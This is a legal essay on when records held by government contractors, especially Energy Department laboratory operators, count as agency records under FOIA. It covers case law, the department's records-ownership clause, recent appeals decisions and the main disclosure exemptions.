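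This was an easier case than the other two. A judge in Colorado later noted that the government had acquired the chimpanzee records and stored them on its own property, while the contractor only operated the facility and kept the records up to date. The case therefore helps someone who wants files from a government-owned site that a company runs, but it is much less useful for documents on a company's own servers.

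### Power that an agency never uses

The D.C. Circuit's *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2011) shows that an agency's legal power over a document can do little to help a requester get it. In September 2008, the agency took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as their conservator, acquiring all of their rights and powers, including title to their documents. Judicial Watch, a watchdog group, asked the agency for the companies' records of political donations.

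Two factors favored Judicial Watch. By agreeing to the takeover, the companies had knowingly given up control of their documents, and nobody disputed that the agency could now do what it liked with them. But a lawyer for the agency swore that no one there had read the donation records, and Judicial Watch had no evidence to the contrary. The court called this fatal to Judicial Watch's case. Since nobody had read the records, they could not have become part of the agency's files either. The agency had never exercised its right to use them, and the court thought that right counted for no more than the unused right to obtain data in *Forsham*.

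The court reasoned that FOIA exists to show the public how agencies make decisions, and that a document the agency neither created nor consulted can't reveal anything about that.

This is true if the question is why an agency acted, but a document that no official opened may show what the agency missed. Suppose a company's test reports recorded dangerous failures for six months while nobody at the Energy Department looked at them. Those reports would be some of the best available evidence of how the department supervised the company. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also fits badly with another 2011 ruling. In that case the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, held that a trial judge was wrong to limit FOIA to records that shed light on government activity.

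The D.C. Circuit's position is still understandable, because the agency had become the legal owner of everything in the files of two enormous companies. If ownership had been enough, anyone could have requested any of those documents, including ones unrelated to the government.

Past possession is not enough to establish control either. In the Ninth Circuit's *American Small Business League v. United States Small Business Administration* (2010), a group requested the 2006 and 2007 cell phone records of the agency's press director. The agency hadn't kept its copies, so only Verizon still had the records. The court held that the agency had no duty to keep the records or to get them back. It found no evidence that the agency had extensively supervised how Verizon produced or managed them. It also observed that only a handful of courts had ever applied constructive control.

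Even in Washington, where *Burka* is binding, requesters often lose when they ask for scientific data. In *ExxonMobil v. Department of Commerce* (2011), the company sought data from studies funded by settlement money it had paid to the federal and Alaskan governments. The judge found that the researchers had worked for a council of trustees, not the agency, and saw no evidence that anyone at the agency had read the data. Another judge in the same court held in 2015 that agencies did not have to disclose health research data because they had neither created nor obtained it, according to the Department of Justice's *Beveridge & Diamond, P.C. v. HHS* (2015).

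### Does control prove creation?

The most serious challenge to *Burka* came in a dispute over a ski resort. A developer wanted to swap about 177 acres of its land for 205 acres of national forest near the Wolf Creek Ski Area in southern Colorado. The Forest Service had to publish an environmental impact statement first. Under an agreement with the agency, the developer hired a consulting firm, Western Ecological Resource, to write the statement, and thirteen subcontractors helped.

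Rocky Mountain Wild, a conservation group, requested the project's records in November 2014, on the day the final statement came out. The Forest Service released what the consultants had shared with it. That left the papers that no Forest Service employee had ever seen, and neither side could say exactly what was in them.

In *Rocky Mountain Wild Inc v. United States Forest Service* (2017), Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado ruled for the agency. He objected that *Burka* lets control substitute for creation, which he called "highly questionable". Under *Tax Analysts*, an agency must create or obtain a document and must also control it. If enough control over a contractor proves that the agency created the document, the first requirement seems redundant.

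But Martínez also worried that if only an agency's own employees could create its records, the agency could give its work to contractors, inspect the results on a visit, and ask them to send only the papers it didn't mind releasing. He doubted that the Supreme Court had meant to allow this. He therefore assumed for argument's sake that the Forest Service had created the consultants' papers, and decided the case on whether the agency controlled them.

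The four factors split evenly. The contract gave the agency ownership of the consultants' work and the right to demand it, but nobody at the agency had read or filed the disputed papers. Martínez called it a close question. He ruled against the group partly because nothing suggested that the papers would help explain the Forest Service's decision.

The best reply to Martínez's objection is that *Burka* uses the word "control" in two senses. To decide who created the tapes, the D.C. Circuit asked who had controlled the work of making them. To decide whether they were agency records when Burka requested them, it asked who controlled the finished tapes. An agency could meet either requirement without meeting the other. If the Energy Department directed every step of a test but never looked at the results and let the company keep them for its own business, it would have created the results through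 the company without controlling them. Conversely, the housing agency had complete legal power over documents it had no part in making. *Burka* therefore keeps both requirements and only recognizes that agencies, like other organizations, can create things through the people they hire.

The D.C. Circuit didn't say how much supervision is enough. It evidently required less than the detailed, day-to-day supervision that would make the contractor itself an agency, since it never suggested that IMS was an agency. If that much supervision were required, *Burka* would add very little.

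Rocky Mountain Wild appealed and lost again in January 2018. In *Rocky Mountain Wild, Inc. v. United States Forest Service* (2018), the Tenth Circuit held that the agency had not created, obtained or controlled the papers. The Forest Service had met the consultants, received briefings and worked through a list of tasks with them, but the court did not consider that to be detailed control of the consultants' daily work. The court also took the Supreme Court's definition of control literally, reasoning that the agency could not control papers that had never come into its possession.

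The judges distinguished *Burka* without saying whether it was right. In that case, the cancer institute had planned to take the tapes, and its lawyers had apparently not contested control. But here the Forest Service had no plans to collect the consultants' papers and strongly contested control.

The Tenth Circuit responded to Martínez's worry about evasion by saying that the facts before it were different and that the Administrative Procedure Act offers a remedy anyway. Under that law, people can challenge an agency's decision in court, where the judge reviews all the material the agency considered, directly or indirectly. Rocky Mountain Wild had brought such a suit over the land swap and won its argument that the agency's record was incomplete.

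That remedy suits a conservation group fighting a land swap better than it suits a reporter. The reporter would need a particular agency decision to challenge and would have to show that the decision had harmed them, and FOIA requires neither. A document that the agency never considered, even indirectly, would not be part of the record under either law.

The Tenth Circuit covers New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. Someone seeking documents that only a contractor there holds would probably do better to sue in Washington, D.C.

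### An appraisal in a virtual vault

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Forest Service* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered facts much like the evasion that worried Martínez. In 2014 Congress directed the Forest Service's parent department to trade about 2,422 acres in Arizona to a mining company, Resolution Copper, for land of equal value. The federal land includes Oak Flat, which is sacred to the San Carlos Apache Tribe and sits above the third-largest known copper deposit in the world. An independent appraiser had to value the land on both sides of the trade.

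The appraiser finished in January 2023 but did not send the Forest Service a copy. He put the appraisal and its supporting data in a password-protected online vault that he paid for himself. Only one Forest Service employee, Gerald Sanchez, could open it, and he could not print, screenshot or forward anything. He and the appraiser discussed the appraisal on video calls that nobody recorded. Sanchez used what he read to write a technical report and a summary to help the secretary of agriculture decide whether to accept the appraisal.

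The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, requested the appraiser's work, and the Forest Service replied that it had no such records. Judge Dabney Friedrich applied the four factors in March 2025.

The contract favored the group on the question of the creator's intent. The appraiser had agreed to deliver paper and electronic copies once the secretary approved the appraisal, so he had never meant to keep control of it permanently. The restrictions on the vault favored the agency, because they kept Sanchez from using the appraisal freely. It also favored the agency that nobody had put the appraisal in its official repository for the land exchange.

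The remaining factor was use, and the evidence for it was strong. The Forest Service admitted that Sanchez had "relied heavily" on the appraisal, and Friedrich doubted that Sanchez could have written his two reports without it. The secretary would use those reports to make the decision. On balance, the appraisal was an agency record.

The factors also split two to two in the Colorado case, but the requester lost. The main difference is that someone at the Forest Service had used the appraisal, while nobody had used the ski resort papers.

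Friedrich reached the opposite result on the data behind the appraisal. The contract provided for handing over those documents too, and they were in the same vault under the same restrictions, but Friedrich found that the evidence did not show Sanchez had used or relied on them. This part of the ruling is less convincing. The test is whether officials read *or* relied on a document, and Friedrich wrote that Sanchez viewed the data in the vault and, in a sentence about the appraisal, that the agency relied on "the appraisal and data". Friedrich seems to have wanted evidence that particular data documents had shaped Sanchez's reports, which is hard for a requester to find when the only reader wasn't allowed to take anything away.

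The ruling also goes further than *Burka*. Friedrich noted the objection from Colorado and answered that the D.C. Circuit had gone through both of the Supreme Court's requirements. That is correct, but the D.C. Circuit found that the cancer institute had supervised the making of the tapes. Friedrich treated the four factors as enough to meet both requirements, without separately asking how closely the Forest Service had supervised the appraisal. In a passage about an exemption, Friedrich wrote that the appraiser had "functioned like an employee", which might have been a sounder basis for finding that the agency had created the appraisal through him.

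The Forest Service released the appraisals on April 22, 2025, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Oak Flat Appraisals Reveal Sweetheart Deal to Resolution Copper* (2025). The appraisals valued the company's land at $9.8 million. A single trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in Washington, so it is uncertain how far they will follow Friedrich's reasoning.

Friedrich should still help the reporter who wants the figures on the Energy Department's test dashboard. In that case, the Forest Service could not escape FOIA just because its employee could look at a document but not download it. The reporter's case may be weaker in two respects. The appraiser in Friedrich had promised to deliver a copy eventually, but the company running the dashboard may have made no such promise. The dashboard also may not store past figures, whereas the appraisal was still in the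 vault when the group sued.

### Why close supervision exposes more records

These rules give officials a reason to supervise contractors less closely, because the more they use a contractor's records, the more they may have to disclose. Suppose two offices at the Energy Department each hire a company to test a computing system. Officials in one office tell the engineers which tests to run, read the raw logs every week and quote them in emails. Officials in the other accept a two-page summary each quarter. A court in Washington might well treat the first company's logs as agency records. The public almost certainly couldn't get the second company's logs, only the summaries, and so would learn less about the project that officials supervised less closely.

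Contractors can take advantage of this too. A company that wants to keep its test results private can brief officials in person, collect the binders afterwards, or offer a portal that blocks downloads. Some of these precautions have innocent explanations. The Oak Flat appraisal contained a mining company's confidential data, which is a good reason to restrict access to it. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Rejects Forest Service's Attempt to Hide Oak Flat Appraisal From Public* (2025) nevertheless called the arrangement a scheme to shield the appraisal from the public. Friedrich didn't have to decide whether that was true, because the agency's motives are not part of the four-factor test.

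None of these cases shows an agency supervising a contractor less closely in order to avoid FOIA, and probably few agencies do. Officials who don't read the test results may have to explain why when something goes wrong, which should worry most of them more than a records request. The incentive to avoid FOIA probably matters most in small decisions. An official who is fairly satisfied with a summary has one more reason not to ask for the full log, and a lawyer reviewing the contract has a reason to leave out the clause that requires the contractor to deliver records.

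Agencies can also choose to make more records subject to FOIA. Under rules from 1987, the Department of Health and Human Services treats the contractors that administer the two original parts of Medicare, the health insurance program for older people, as part of the department for FOIA purposes. In 2011, a judge in Connecticut ruled against a group seeking the records of the private insurers that run the newer Medicare Advantage plans, partly because the department had never extended the rule to those insurers. The Federal Reserve Board had a similar rule that treated certain files at the regional Reserve Banks as Board records, and in 2010 an appeals court required the Board to search those files.

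The Energy Department could do much the same by contract. If it required the company to deliver every full test report within a month, the department would have its own copies, and a reporter would no longer need to prove how closely anyone had supervised the tests.

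## Who owns the records of the Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department's contracts make most of the records at its laboratories government property, and a department rule lets the public request these records even when only the contractor has them. A reporter who wants an experiment log from Los Alamos may therefore not have to show that any official directed the experiment or read the log. But the same contracts give the contractor ownership of several kinds of records. For those, the reporter has to rely on the four-factor test, and the contract counts against the request.

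### How the department's rule works

The first paragraph of 10 C.F.R. § 1004.3(b) commits the Department of Energy to release any record that a contract makes government property, even if only the contractor has it, unless a FOIA exemption applies. The department therefore can't refuse a request for such a record just because it has no copy. The FAA had no duty to search a contractor's files in *Rojas*, but the Department of Energy has accepted roughly that duty for the records it owns.

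The second paragraph makes an exception for two kinds of government-owned records. One is technical data and related business information, if the contractor certifies that disclosure would harm their commercial value. The other is information for which the contractor claims a legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice. The department will release these records only if the government possesses them and no exemption applies.

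Suppose a laboratory's operator has written two government-owned reports on a new battery and sent only the first to the department. A reporter asks for both, and the operator certifies that releasing either would hurt the battery's commercial value. The department has to treat the first report like any other agency record and can withhold it only under an exemption. The operator's certificate is enough to keep the second report from being released, because only the operator has it. The rule doesn't require the department to check whether the certificate is correct.

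The department can still send for the second report. The rule preserves the department's right to demand any record it owns, to obtain the contractor's other records where the contract allows, and to decide what happens to them, including whether to publish them. The exception would no longer apply once the battery report arrived in Washington. The reporter can ask an official to send for it, but the rule doesn't require the official to agree.

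The rule also commits the department to applying these policies in a way that maximizes disclosure of records about the environment, public health or safety, and employee grievances. If a study of a chemical leak also contained valuable data about the laboratory's process, for example, a requester could argue that the department should send for the study instead of accepting the operator's certificate. That is a reasonable argument to make to the department, but a judge might find the commitment hard to enforce, because the rule doesn't specify what an official must do to maximize disclosure.

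The commitment on employee grievances is weaker than it looks because the rule's first paragraph covers only government-owned records. The department's standard contract clause makes records of employee relations and employee concerns the contractor's property, so the paragraph doesn't cover most of the files in which a laboratory would record a grievance.

### What belongs to the government and what to the contractor

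That clause is the Department of Energy's *Access to and ownership of records* (2024), section 970.5204-3 of title 48 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, must put it in every management and operating contract. The Department of Energy's *Contract clause* (2024) also requires it in other contracts that contain certain terms on safety or radiation.

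Under the clause, every record that the contractor acquires or generates in performing the contract is government property unless it falls into one of five categories. This default helps requesters a good deal because experiment logs, design drawings and safety reports belong to the government even if the contract doesn't list them, as do kinds of records that nobody anticipated when the contract was signed.

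Employment records are the broadest category of contractor-owned records. They include personnel and medical files, salaries and benefits, drug tests, and labor negotiations. They also cover ethics and employee concerns, investigations of research misconduct, and other investigations of employees that the contractor conducted under an expectation of confidentiality. The contractor does not own files that the contract places in a Privacy Act system of records, which is a set of personal files that the contractor keeps under the federal privacy law. The category includes an engineer's medical history, which most people would agree should stay private, and also the records a reporter would need to find out how a laboratory handled a warning from that engineer.

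The contractor also owns its confidential financial information, its internal corporate governance records, and its correspondence with parts of the company away from the site, such as headquarters. The wording does not limit this correspondence by subject, so a laboratory director's email to headquarters about a failed test appears to belong to the company, although the same email to a colleague on site would belong to the government.

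The contractor also owns its procurement records, except for financial records that the government needs to check the contract's costs. The public can therefore request the accounts that show what a laboratory spent on a computer, but usually not the bids the laboratory compared before buying it. The clause describes procurement records as "records relating to any procurement action by the contractor", and the department has read that phrase broadly.

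Another category covers the contractor's legal opinions, litigation files and privileged documents. The last category covers records from technology transfer, the process by which laboratories license their inventions to companies. It includes signed licenses and related papers, protected information from CRADAs, and patent and copyright files where the contractor has kept the rights. A reporter could get the government-owned notebooks that describe an invention, subject to the exemptions, but be unable to find out what a company paid to use it.

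The department can inspect, copy and audit any record that the contractor has acquired or generated under the contract, including those the contractor owns, and the contractor must deliver them to a place the department chooses. The Department of Energy's *Access to and ownership of records*, a companion rule, lets contracting officers agree to contractor ownership only if these rights remain unlimited. The department needs these rights to oversee its contractors under the Atomic Energy Act and other laws. Federal auditors have access to many of the same files under their own powers. Under *Forsham*, the public gains nothing from the department's rights unless officials use them. If officials copy a file and base a decision on it, someone requesting that file has a much better case.

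Ownership can also change when a contract ends. Government-owned records then go to a federal records center, the National Archives, the next contractor or wherever else the contracting officer directs. The government can ask for the contractor-owned records too, as originals or copies, and title passes on delivery. A change of operator could therefore make an old procurement file government property. But title can go to the new operator instead of the department, which would do little to help a requester.

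Until then, the contractor must keep all the records, including its own, for the periods that the National Archives has approved. The clause also covers records that the contractor inherited from an earlier operator, however old they are.

Subcontractors are a larger gap. The laboratory operator must include the clause only in subcontracts that involve radiation or on-site work that could expose people to asbestos, toxic chemicals or similar hazards. A software company that writes a program for the laboratory in its own offices would normally fall outside these terms, so the clause wouldn't make its internal files government property. The finished work it delivers to the laboratory should be easier to get, because the operator acquires it in performing the contract. But in 2026 the department treated work of this kind as procurement records.

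### Whether the recent rewrites changed anything

In 2024, while rewriting its procurement rules, the department cut every category of contractor-owned records from the clause except employment records. The new version took effect on December 13. On July 7, 2025, the Department of Energy (2025) restored the other four categories, explaining that it had never meant to remove them. It noted that without them, far fewer records would belong to contractors, and people could dispute whether the rest were federal records. It didn't ask for public comments, because the restored text had already gone through that process years earlier.

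This probably made little difference to the existing laboratories, whose contracts had their own copies of the clause. But a requester who wants records under a contract from those seven months should check whether it still contains the short version. If it does, the company's procurement files, legal papers and letters to headquarters may be government property.

The 2024 rewrite made another change that is still in place. The Department of Energy's *Access to and ownership of records* (2014), the previous version, required the contracting officer to choose which of the five categories would go to the contractor. The current clause gives the contractor all five. The companion rule for contracting officers still refers to the instruction for making this choice, although the clause no longer contains it. An official who wanted a more open laboratory might still be able to negotiate a shorter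 list, but would now have to depart from the standard text instead of just filling it in.

Another rewrite began in 2025, when President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing. Agencies are adopting the new text through "class deviations", which let officials use it before the formal rulemaking. In October 2025, the Department of Energy's *PF 2026-01 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 17* (2025) adopted the new text for the part that defines management and operating contracts. In June 2026 the department was updating its own rules on contract administration in the same way (Department of Energy 2026), and on June 30 it issued another deviation, on extraordinary contractual actions (Department of Energy 2026).

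The records clause is in a different part of the rules from all three. The department's appeals office was still quoting the clause in its familiar form in July 2026, so the overhaul does not seem to have changed it yet. The formal rulemaking could still change it.

The disclosure rule in title 10 has been more stable; the department last amended it in December 2016. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* listed expiry dates for many of its regulations, but not for the part that contains its FOIA rules. The department withdrew the plan after critical comments, according to the law firm Foley's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), although a companion proposal could revive it.

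### What ownership has meant in court

The broadest statement a court has made about ownership comes from a dispute over a telephone directory. In February 1986 Ernest Gutierrez asked the Army for the directory of the Radford Army Ammunition Plant in Virginia. It listed the plant's staff, departments and buildings. The Army was willing to release everything except home telephone numbers, but Hercules, the company that ran the plant, sued to block the release. Hercules argued that the directory wasn't an agency record because Hercules had compiled it.

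In *Hercules, Incorporated v. Marsh* (1988), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, ruled against Hercules. The government had paid the entire cost of the directory, which carried a notice that it was government property. Chief Judge Harrison Winter wrote that this was enough to make the directory an agency record.

Winter's statement went further than the case required. The trial judge, Glen Williams, had noted that the Army already had the directory, and the Army wanted to release it. So the Fourth Circuit did not have to decide whether ownership alone would make a document public if only the contractor had it. The D.C. Circuit's later ruling on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that ownership is not always enough, since the requester lost even though the housing agency had title to the companies' documents.

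*Los Alamos Study Group v. Department of Energy* (1998) tested who owned records at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the University of California then ran. The Study Group, a local organization that monitors the laboratory, sued in October 1997 because six of its records requests had gone unanswered. It wanted unclassified descriptions of nuclear weapons projects and documents about a plan to store several more tons of plutonium. It had also requested records of staff travel and public relations spending, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Public Interest Group Sues DOE for Descriptions Of Los Alamos Nuclear Weapons* (1997).

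The department argued that the court had no power to apply FOIA to the laboratory at all, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's own account of the ruling, *Judge Orders DOE to Release Lab Records to Public Interest Group* (1998). The department did not claim that any exemption covered the records. In July 1998, Magistrate Judge Donald Svet rejected the department's argument, held that all the records were agency records, and gave the department 20 days to answer the six requests in full.

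Sekera and Agostino (2017), in *Freedom of Information Act (In)Applicability to Government Contractors*, reproduce the key part of the reasoning. Svet found that the contract established that the department intended to keep control of the records and to "use or dispose of them as they see fit". The department's regulation reinforced that conclusion.

This is the clearest example of a contract settling who controls the records. If the contractor has agreed that its records are government property, the requester should normally win on the first two of the four factors, intent and freedom of use, even without knowing what the records contain. It is much harder for an outsider to prove that officials read or filed a document.

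A requester who wins on two factors can still lose the case. The requester in the Colorado ski resort case lost even though the Forest Service owned the consultants' work. Someone who wants a government-owned record from an Energy Department laboratory can also rely on the department's rule, which covers records that only the contractor possesses, whether or not an official has ever opened them.

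Svet's decision is a fairly weak precedent. It came from a trial court, and the Tenth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in New Mexico, later treated possession as essential to control in the ski resort case. Taken literally, that requirement would exclude a government-owned log that has never left Los Alamos. The requester's best answer is that courts generally expect agencies to follow their own published rules. That should be persuasive, but a department determined to fight the request could still cite the ski resort case.

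In *Reich*, the Oak Ridge case in which a company vice president took the final report away after each meeting, the contract favored the contractor. Eugenie Samuel Reich, a freelance science reporter, sought the report of an investigation into alleged research fraud at the laboratory. An independent committee had cleared the scientists. The department owned more than 99% of the physical property at the site, but under the standard clause UT-Battelle, the contractor running the laboratory, owned the records of misconduct investigations.

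In *Reich v. U.S. Department of Energy*, Judge Nathaniel Gorton treated the ownership clause as evidence of the company's intent, but not as decisive. For the draft, which the company had emailed to the department, the clause did not even decide the first factor. Gorton also asked what officials had done with the report, which would have been unnecessary if contractor ownership settled the question by itself.

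Reich had won this argument inside the department. In November 2007 its appeals office found that the report was an agency record, because officials had relied on it to decide that the company had investigated properly. The office ordered the department to release the report or justify withholding it. The department then claimed that its archived copy was only a draft and that exemptions protected it in any case. The appeals office accepted the exemptions in October 2008. In court, officials swore that they had relied on the company's presentation, not on the report. Gorton did not defer to the 2007 finding, because the court had nine sworn declarations that the appeals office had not seen.

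So a requester can lose a victory won earlier, because judges consider FOIA disputes afresh. The department also benefited because federal policy on research misconduct had not worked as written. The policy required institutions to send the agency the investigative report and the evidence when they finished. If UT-Battelle had done so in the ordinary way, the department would have had a final copy to keep. Reich might still not have got it, because Gorton added on reconsideration in August 2011 that two privacy exemptions would have protected the report even if it had been an agency record.

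### The moon reactor requests

The most revealing recent decisions concern a nuclear reactor for the moon. Battelle Energy Alliance, which runs Idaho National Laboratory for the Energy Department, had invited companies to design the reactor, a "fission surface power" system for NASA. On August 19 and 20, 2025, John Vistica sent the department's Idaho office two requests for records about the project.

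In one request, Vistica asked for the agreement under which the government had assigned Battelle to run the competition, including any amendments and task orders. Vistica also asked for documents about Battelle's duties as custodian of the records and for any related agreements between the department and NASA. The Idaho office refused in November, saying that Battelle had "exercised its contractual right to withhold its contractor-owned records" and that the office's own search had found nothing.

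Vistica appealed to the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals and won in February 2026 (*In the Matter of John T. Vistica*, Department of Energy, 2026). The appeals office could not tell which records Battelle was supposed to own. The Idaho office had called the whole matter a Battelle procurement, without considering that some of the documents might be unrelated to it. This was a serious weakness, because it is hard to see how a company could own an agreement between two federal agencies.

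When the appeals office asked for an explanation, the Idaho office forwarded an email from a Battelle employee. The appeals office held that the Idaho office, as the federal body, had to justify withholding the records and could not leave its legal arguments to the contractor.

The appeals office also held, citing *Burka*, that a contractor-owned record can still be an agency record. The Idaho office therefore had to find out whether its staff had ever had copies, read them or relied on them, and what it was free to do with them. The Idaho office's search was also inadequate, or at least undocumented. When asked how it had searched its own files, it had described Battelle's search of Battelle's files. The appeals office sent the case back for a new search and a new decision, but did not order it to release any document.

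The decision corrects a habit that federal officials can easily fall into when they handle requests, which is just passing on the contractor's answer about who owns the files. The contractor usually knows much more about the files than the official does, but it has a direct interest in calling them its own. If the official relies on its answer alone, nobody on the government's side has applied the law.

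In his other request, Vistica asked for the reactor design document that each team of companies had completed, with the main text of every page blacked out. That would have left little more than title pages, headers, footers and information such as document numbers and dates. The Idaho office refused this request too, withdrew its refusal after he appealed, and refused again in April 2026 with a longer explanation.

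This time he lost. In the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of John Vistica* (July 2026), the appeals office reasoned that asking companies for proposals is a procurement action, so the design documents sent in response to Battelle's request were records relating to procurement. The exception for financial records didn't apply because the documents described a reactor, not the costs of the contract, so Battelle owned them.

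The appeals office then found that all four factors favored the department. Battelle had refused to give up control of the documents. The department could inspect, copy and audit them, but this fell "far short" of being able to dispose of them as it liked. There was no evidence that anyone in the Idaho office had seen them, and a search of the office's files had found none of them.

The first step is the weakest. The appeals office cited two earlier decisions on this point. One requester had wanted a request for proposals for elevator inspections, and the other a contract that resulted from such a request. Both were purchasing documents, whereas Vistica wanted designs that were part of the purchase itself, since the companies had been hired to produce them. The words "relating to any procurement action" can cover those designs, but they would then cover almost anything a laboratory gets from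 an outside company, including research reports and software. On that reading, an operator could pay another company to do work that would otherwise produce government-owned records, and the records would be contractor-owned instead.

A narrower reading would limit the category to the process of buying, such as bids, evaluations and negotiations. The product itself would fall under the general rule that whatever the contractor acquires in performing its contract is government property. This reading fits the clause at least as well, and companies could still protect their designs under the exemption for confidential business information. For now, though, requesters will face the department's reading unless one of them challenges it in court.

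Vistica may find it simpler to request the designs from NASA. He argued that NASA owned them because it had directed and paid for the work, and he produced evidence that NASA managers had received the completed studies. The appeals office answered that it could not make FOIA decisions for another agency. If NASA has copies, he would avoid the question of what Battelle owns, although NASA could still claim exemptions.

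The appeals office asked less of the department in an earlier decision, *In the Matter of Larry W. Long* (2012), which concerned the records behind a study of pay and benefits at UCOR, a contractor at Oak Ridge. The office found that the contract made such records the contractor's property and denied the appeal because of that "explicit language". By 2026 it was treating ownership as only part of the inquiry, which is closer to how Gorton and the D.C. Circuit have approached the question.

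Requesters still usually lose when a file clearly falls into a contractor-owned category and officials have never used it. In June 2025 Jennifer Harvey asked for records about Bernard Harden Porter, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project. The University of California, which runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found his personnel file and said it was contractor-owned. The department agreed and said it had never possessed, read or relied on the file.

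Harvey appealed on a different issue, whether the department should also have searched a physics laboratory at Princeton University. The Department of Energy's appeals office ruled against her in January 2026 because that laboratory had never been part of the department's system (*In the Matter of Jennifer Harvey*, 2026). Nobody asked the office to decide whether a file on a wartime physicist should still belong to the contractor some eighty years later. The clause would probably have settled that question, since it applies to records of any date. That outcome is hard to justify as policy when the file concerns one of the most important government projects in history and the contractor can have little commercial interest in it.

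### The government's grades for its contractors

A reporter can avoid many of these problems by requesting records that federal officials wrote about a contractor. In 2012 Nuclear Watch New Mexico, another group that monitors the weapons laboratories, sued for the government's performance evaluations of its nuclear weapons contractors, and the government released them.

The standard clause covers only records that a contractor acquires or generates, so it couldn't have made those evaluations the contractors' property. Because the government had written them itself, the group didn't need to prove constructive control, though it still had to sue. An evaluation contains much less detail than the files behind it. But if a laboratory's records of a safety complaint belong to the contractor, the officials' opinion of how the laboratory handled the complaint may be the best account the public can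 get.

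## What may be withheld once the government has the document

A reporter who proves that a contractor's test reports are agency records can still be refused access to them. The Energy Department may claim several exemptions for the same page, and it can withhold the page if any one of them applies. Four of the nine exemptions matter most for contractors' material: those for classified information (Exemption 1), information that other statutes require to be kept secret (Exemption 3), confidential business information (Exemption 4) and the government's internal deliberations (Exemption 5).

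### Classified information

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) applied the criteria in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. An official with the authority to classify must classify the information. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must concern a subject listed in the order, such as weapons, intelligence, or technology related to national security. The official must expect its unauthorized release to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

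A contractor's report can easily meet these criteria, because the contractor writes it for the government. A company's private research is generally outside the order until the government gains some control over it.

The order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but a requester will find that motive very hard to prove without reading the document. Officials can classify a document even after someone has requested it, as long as the government has not already released it. They must do this one document at a time, and the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official must take part or direct the work.

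Sometimes an agency refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA secretly had built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, using one of Howard Hughes's companies as cover. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit accepted that the agency could respond this way to a request for records about the ship, if it publicly explained its reasons in as much detail as it could. An agency might give the same response if someone asked whether it had a secret contract with an AI company, and the requester would then have no list of withheld documents to challenge.

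### Secrecy that other laws require

Exemption 3 applies when another statute keeps the information secret. That statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding the information or specify what kinds of information it covers. If Congress passed it after October 28, 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. If the statute qualifies, the judge decides only whether the document falls within it. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted, including one that protects guidance on labor relations.

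The strictest of these laws for a national laboratory is the Atomic Energy Act. It controls "Restricted Data", meaning data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even at a private company and even if no official has classified it, until the government declassifies it or removes it from the category. A contractor's test of whether an AI model could help design a warhead might therefore contain Restricted Data from the first draft.

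The law on CRADAs, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, forbids agencies to disclose trade secrets and confidential business information that they obtain from the outside partner. The agency may also withhold results of the joint research from the public for up to five years, even if federal scientists produced them, as long as the results would have been confidential had they come from the partner.

When a company seeks an other transaction award from the Department of War, 10 U.S.C. 4021 protects its proposal and supporting documents, as well as business plans and technical information it submits in confidence. Nobody can use FOIA to compel their release for five years after the department receives them. A requester can try again when the period ends, but AI changes so quickly that a model from 2021 would now be mostly of historical interest.

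Under 41 U.S.C. 4702, an agency may not release a proposal that a contractor submitted in a competition for an ordinary contract unless the resulting contract sets it out or incorporates it by reference. This protection has no time limit, so the public can never use FOIA to get a losing bid. The public may get the winner's safety plan if the contract incorporates it, subject to the other exemptions. A contracting officer can incorporate the plan by adding one sentence to the contract, probably without thinking about FOIA.

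Other secrecy laws could matter for AI, such as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which protects information that the Commerce Department obtains while running export controls. In 2026 a court rejected a requester's narrower reading of that protection, according to FOIA Advisor.

### A company's confidential information

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that an agency obtained from a person, including a company. For 45 years, most courts asked whether releasing the information would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

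The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, wanted to know how much each store had received from food stamps between 2005 and 2010. The Agriculture Department released the stores' names and addresses but not their sales. After a trial, a judge found that the figures might help competitors somewhat but wouldn't cause substantial harm, and ordered their release. The department accepted the ruling, but a grocers' trade association took the case to the Supreme Court.

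The association won six to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "confidential" in the statute means private or secret, and that the text doesn't require substantial harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is necessary.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters on this point, agreed that the old test was too strict but would still have required some genuine harm to the company's business. He worried that the majority's test would let companies and agencies withhold information from the public merely because they found it convenient or were nervous about disclosure. Gorsuch's reading of the word "confidential" is more convincing, but Breyer was right about the practical effect, because a company can now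 meet most of the test through its own practices. If it never publishes its safety tests and the Energy Department promises to keep them private, the reporter gains little by proving that no competitor would care about them.

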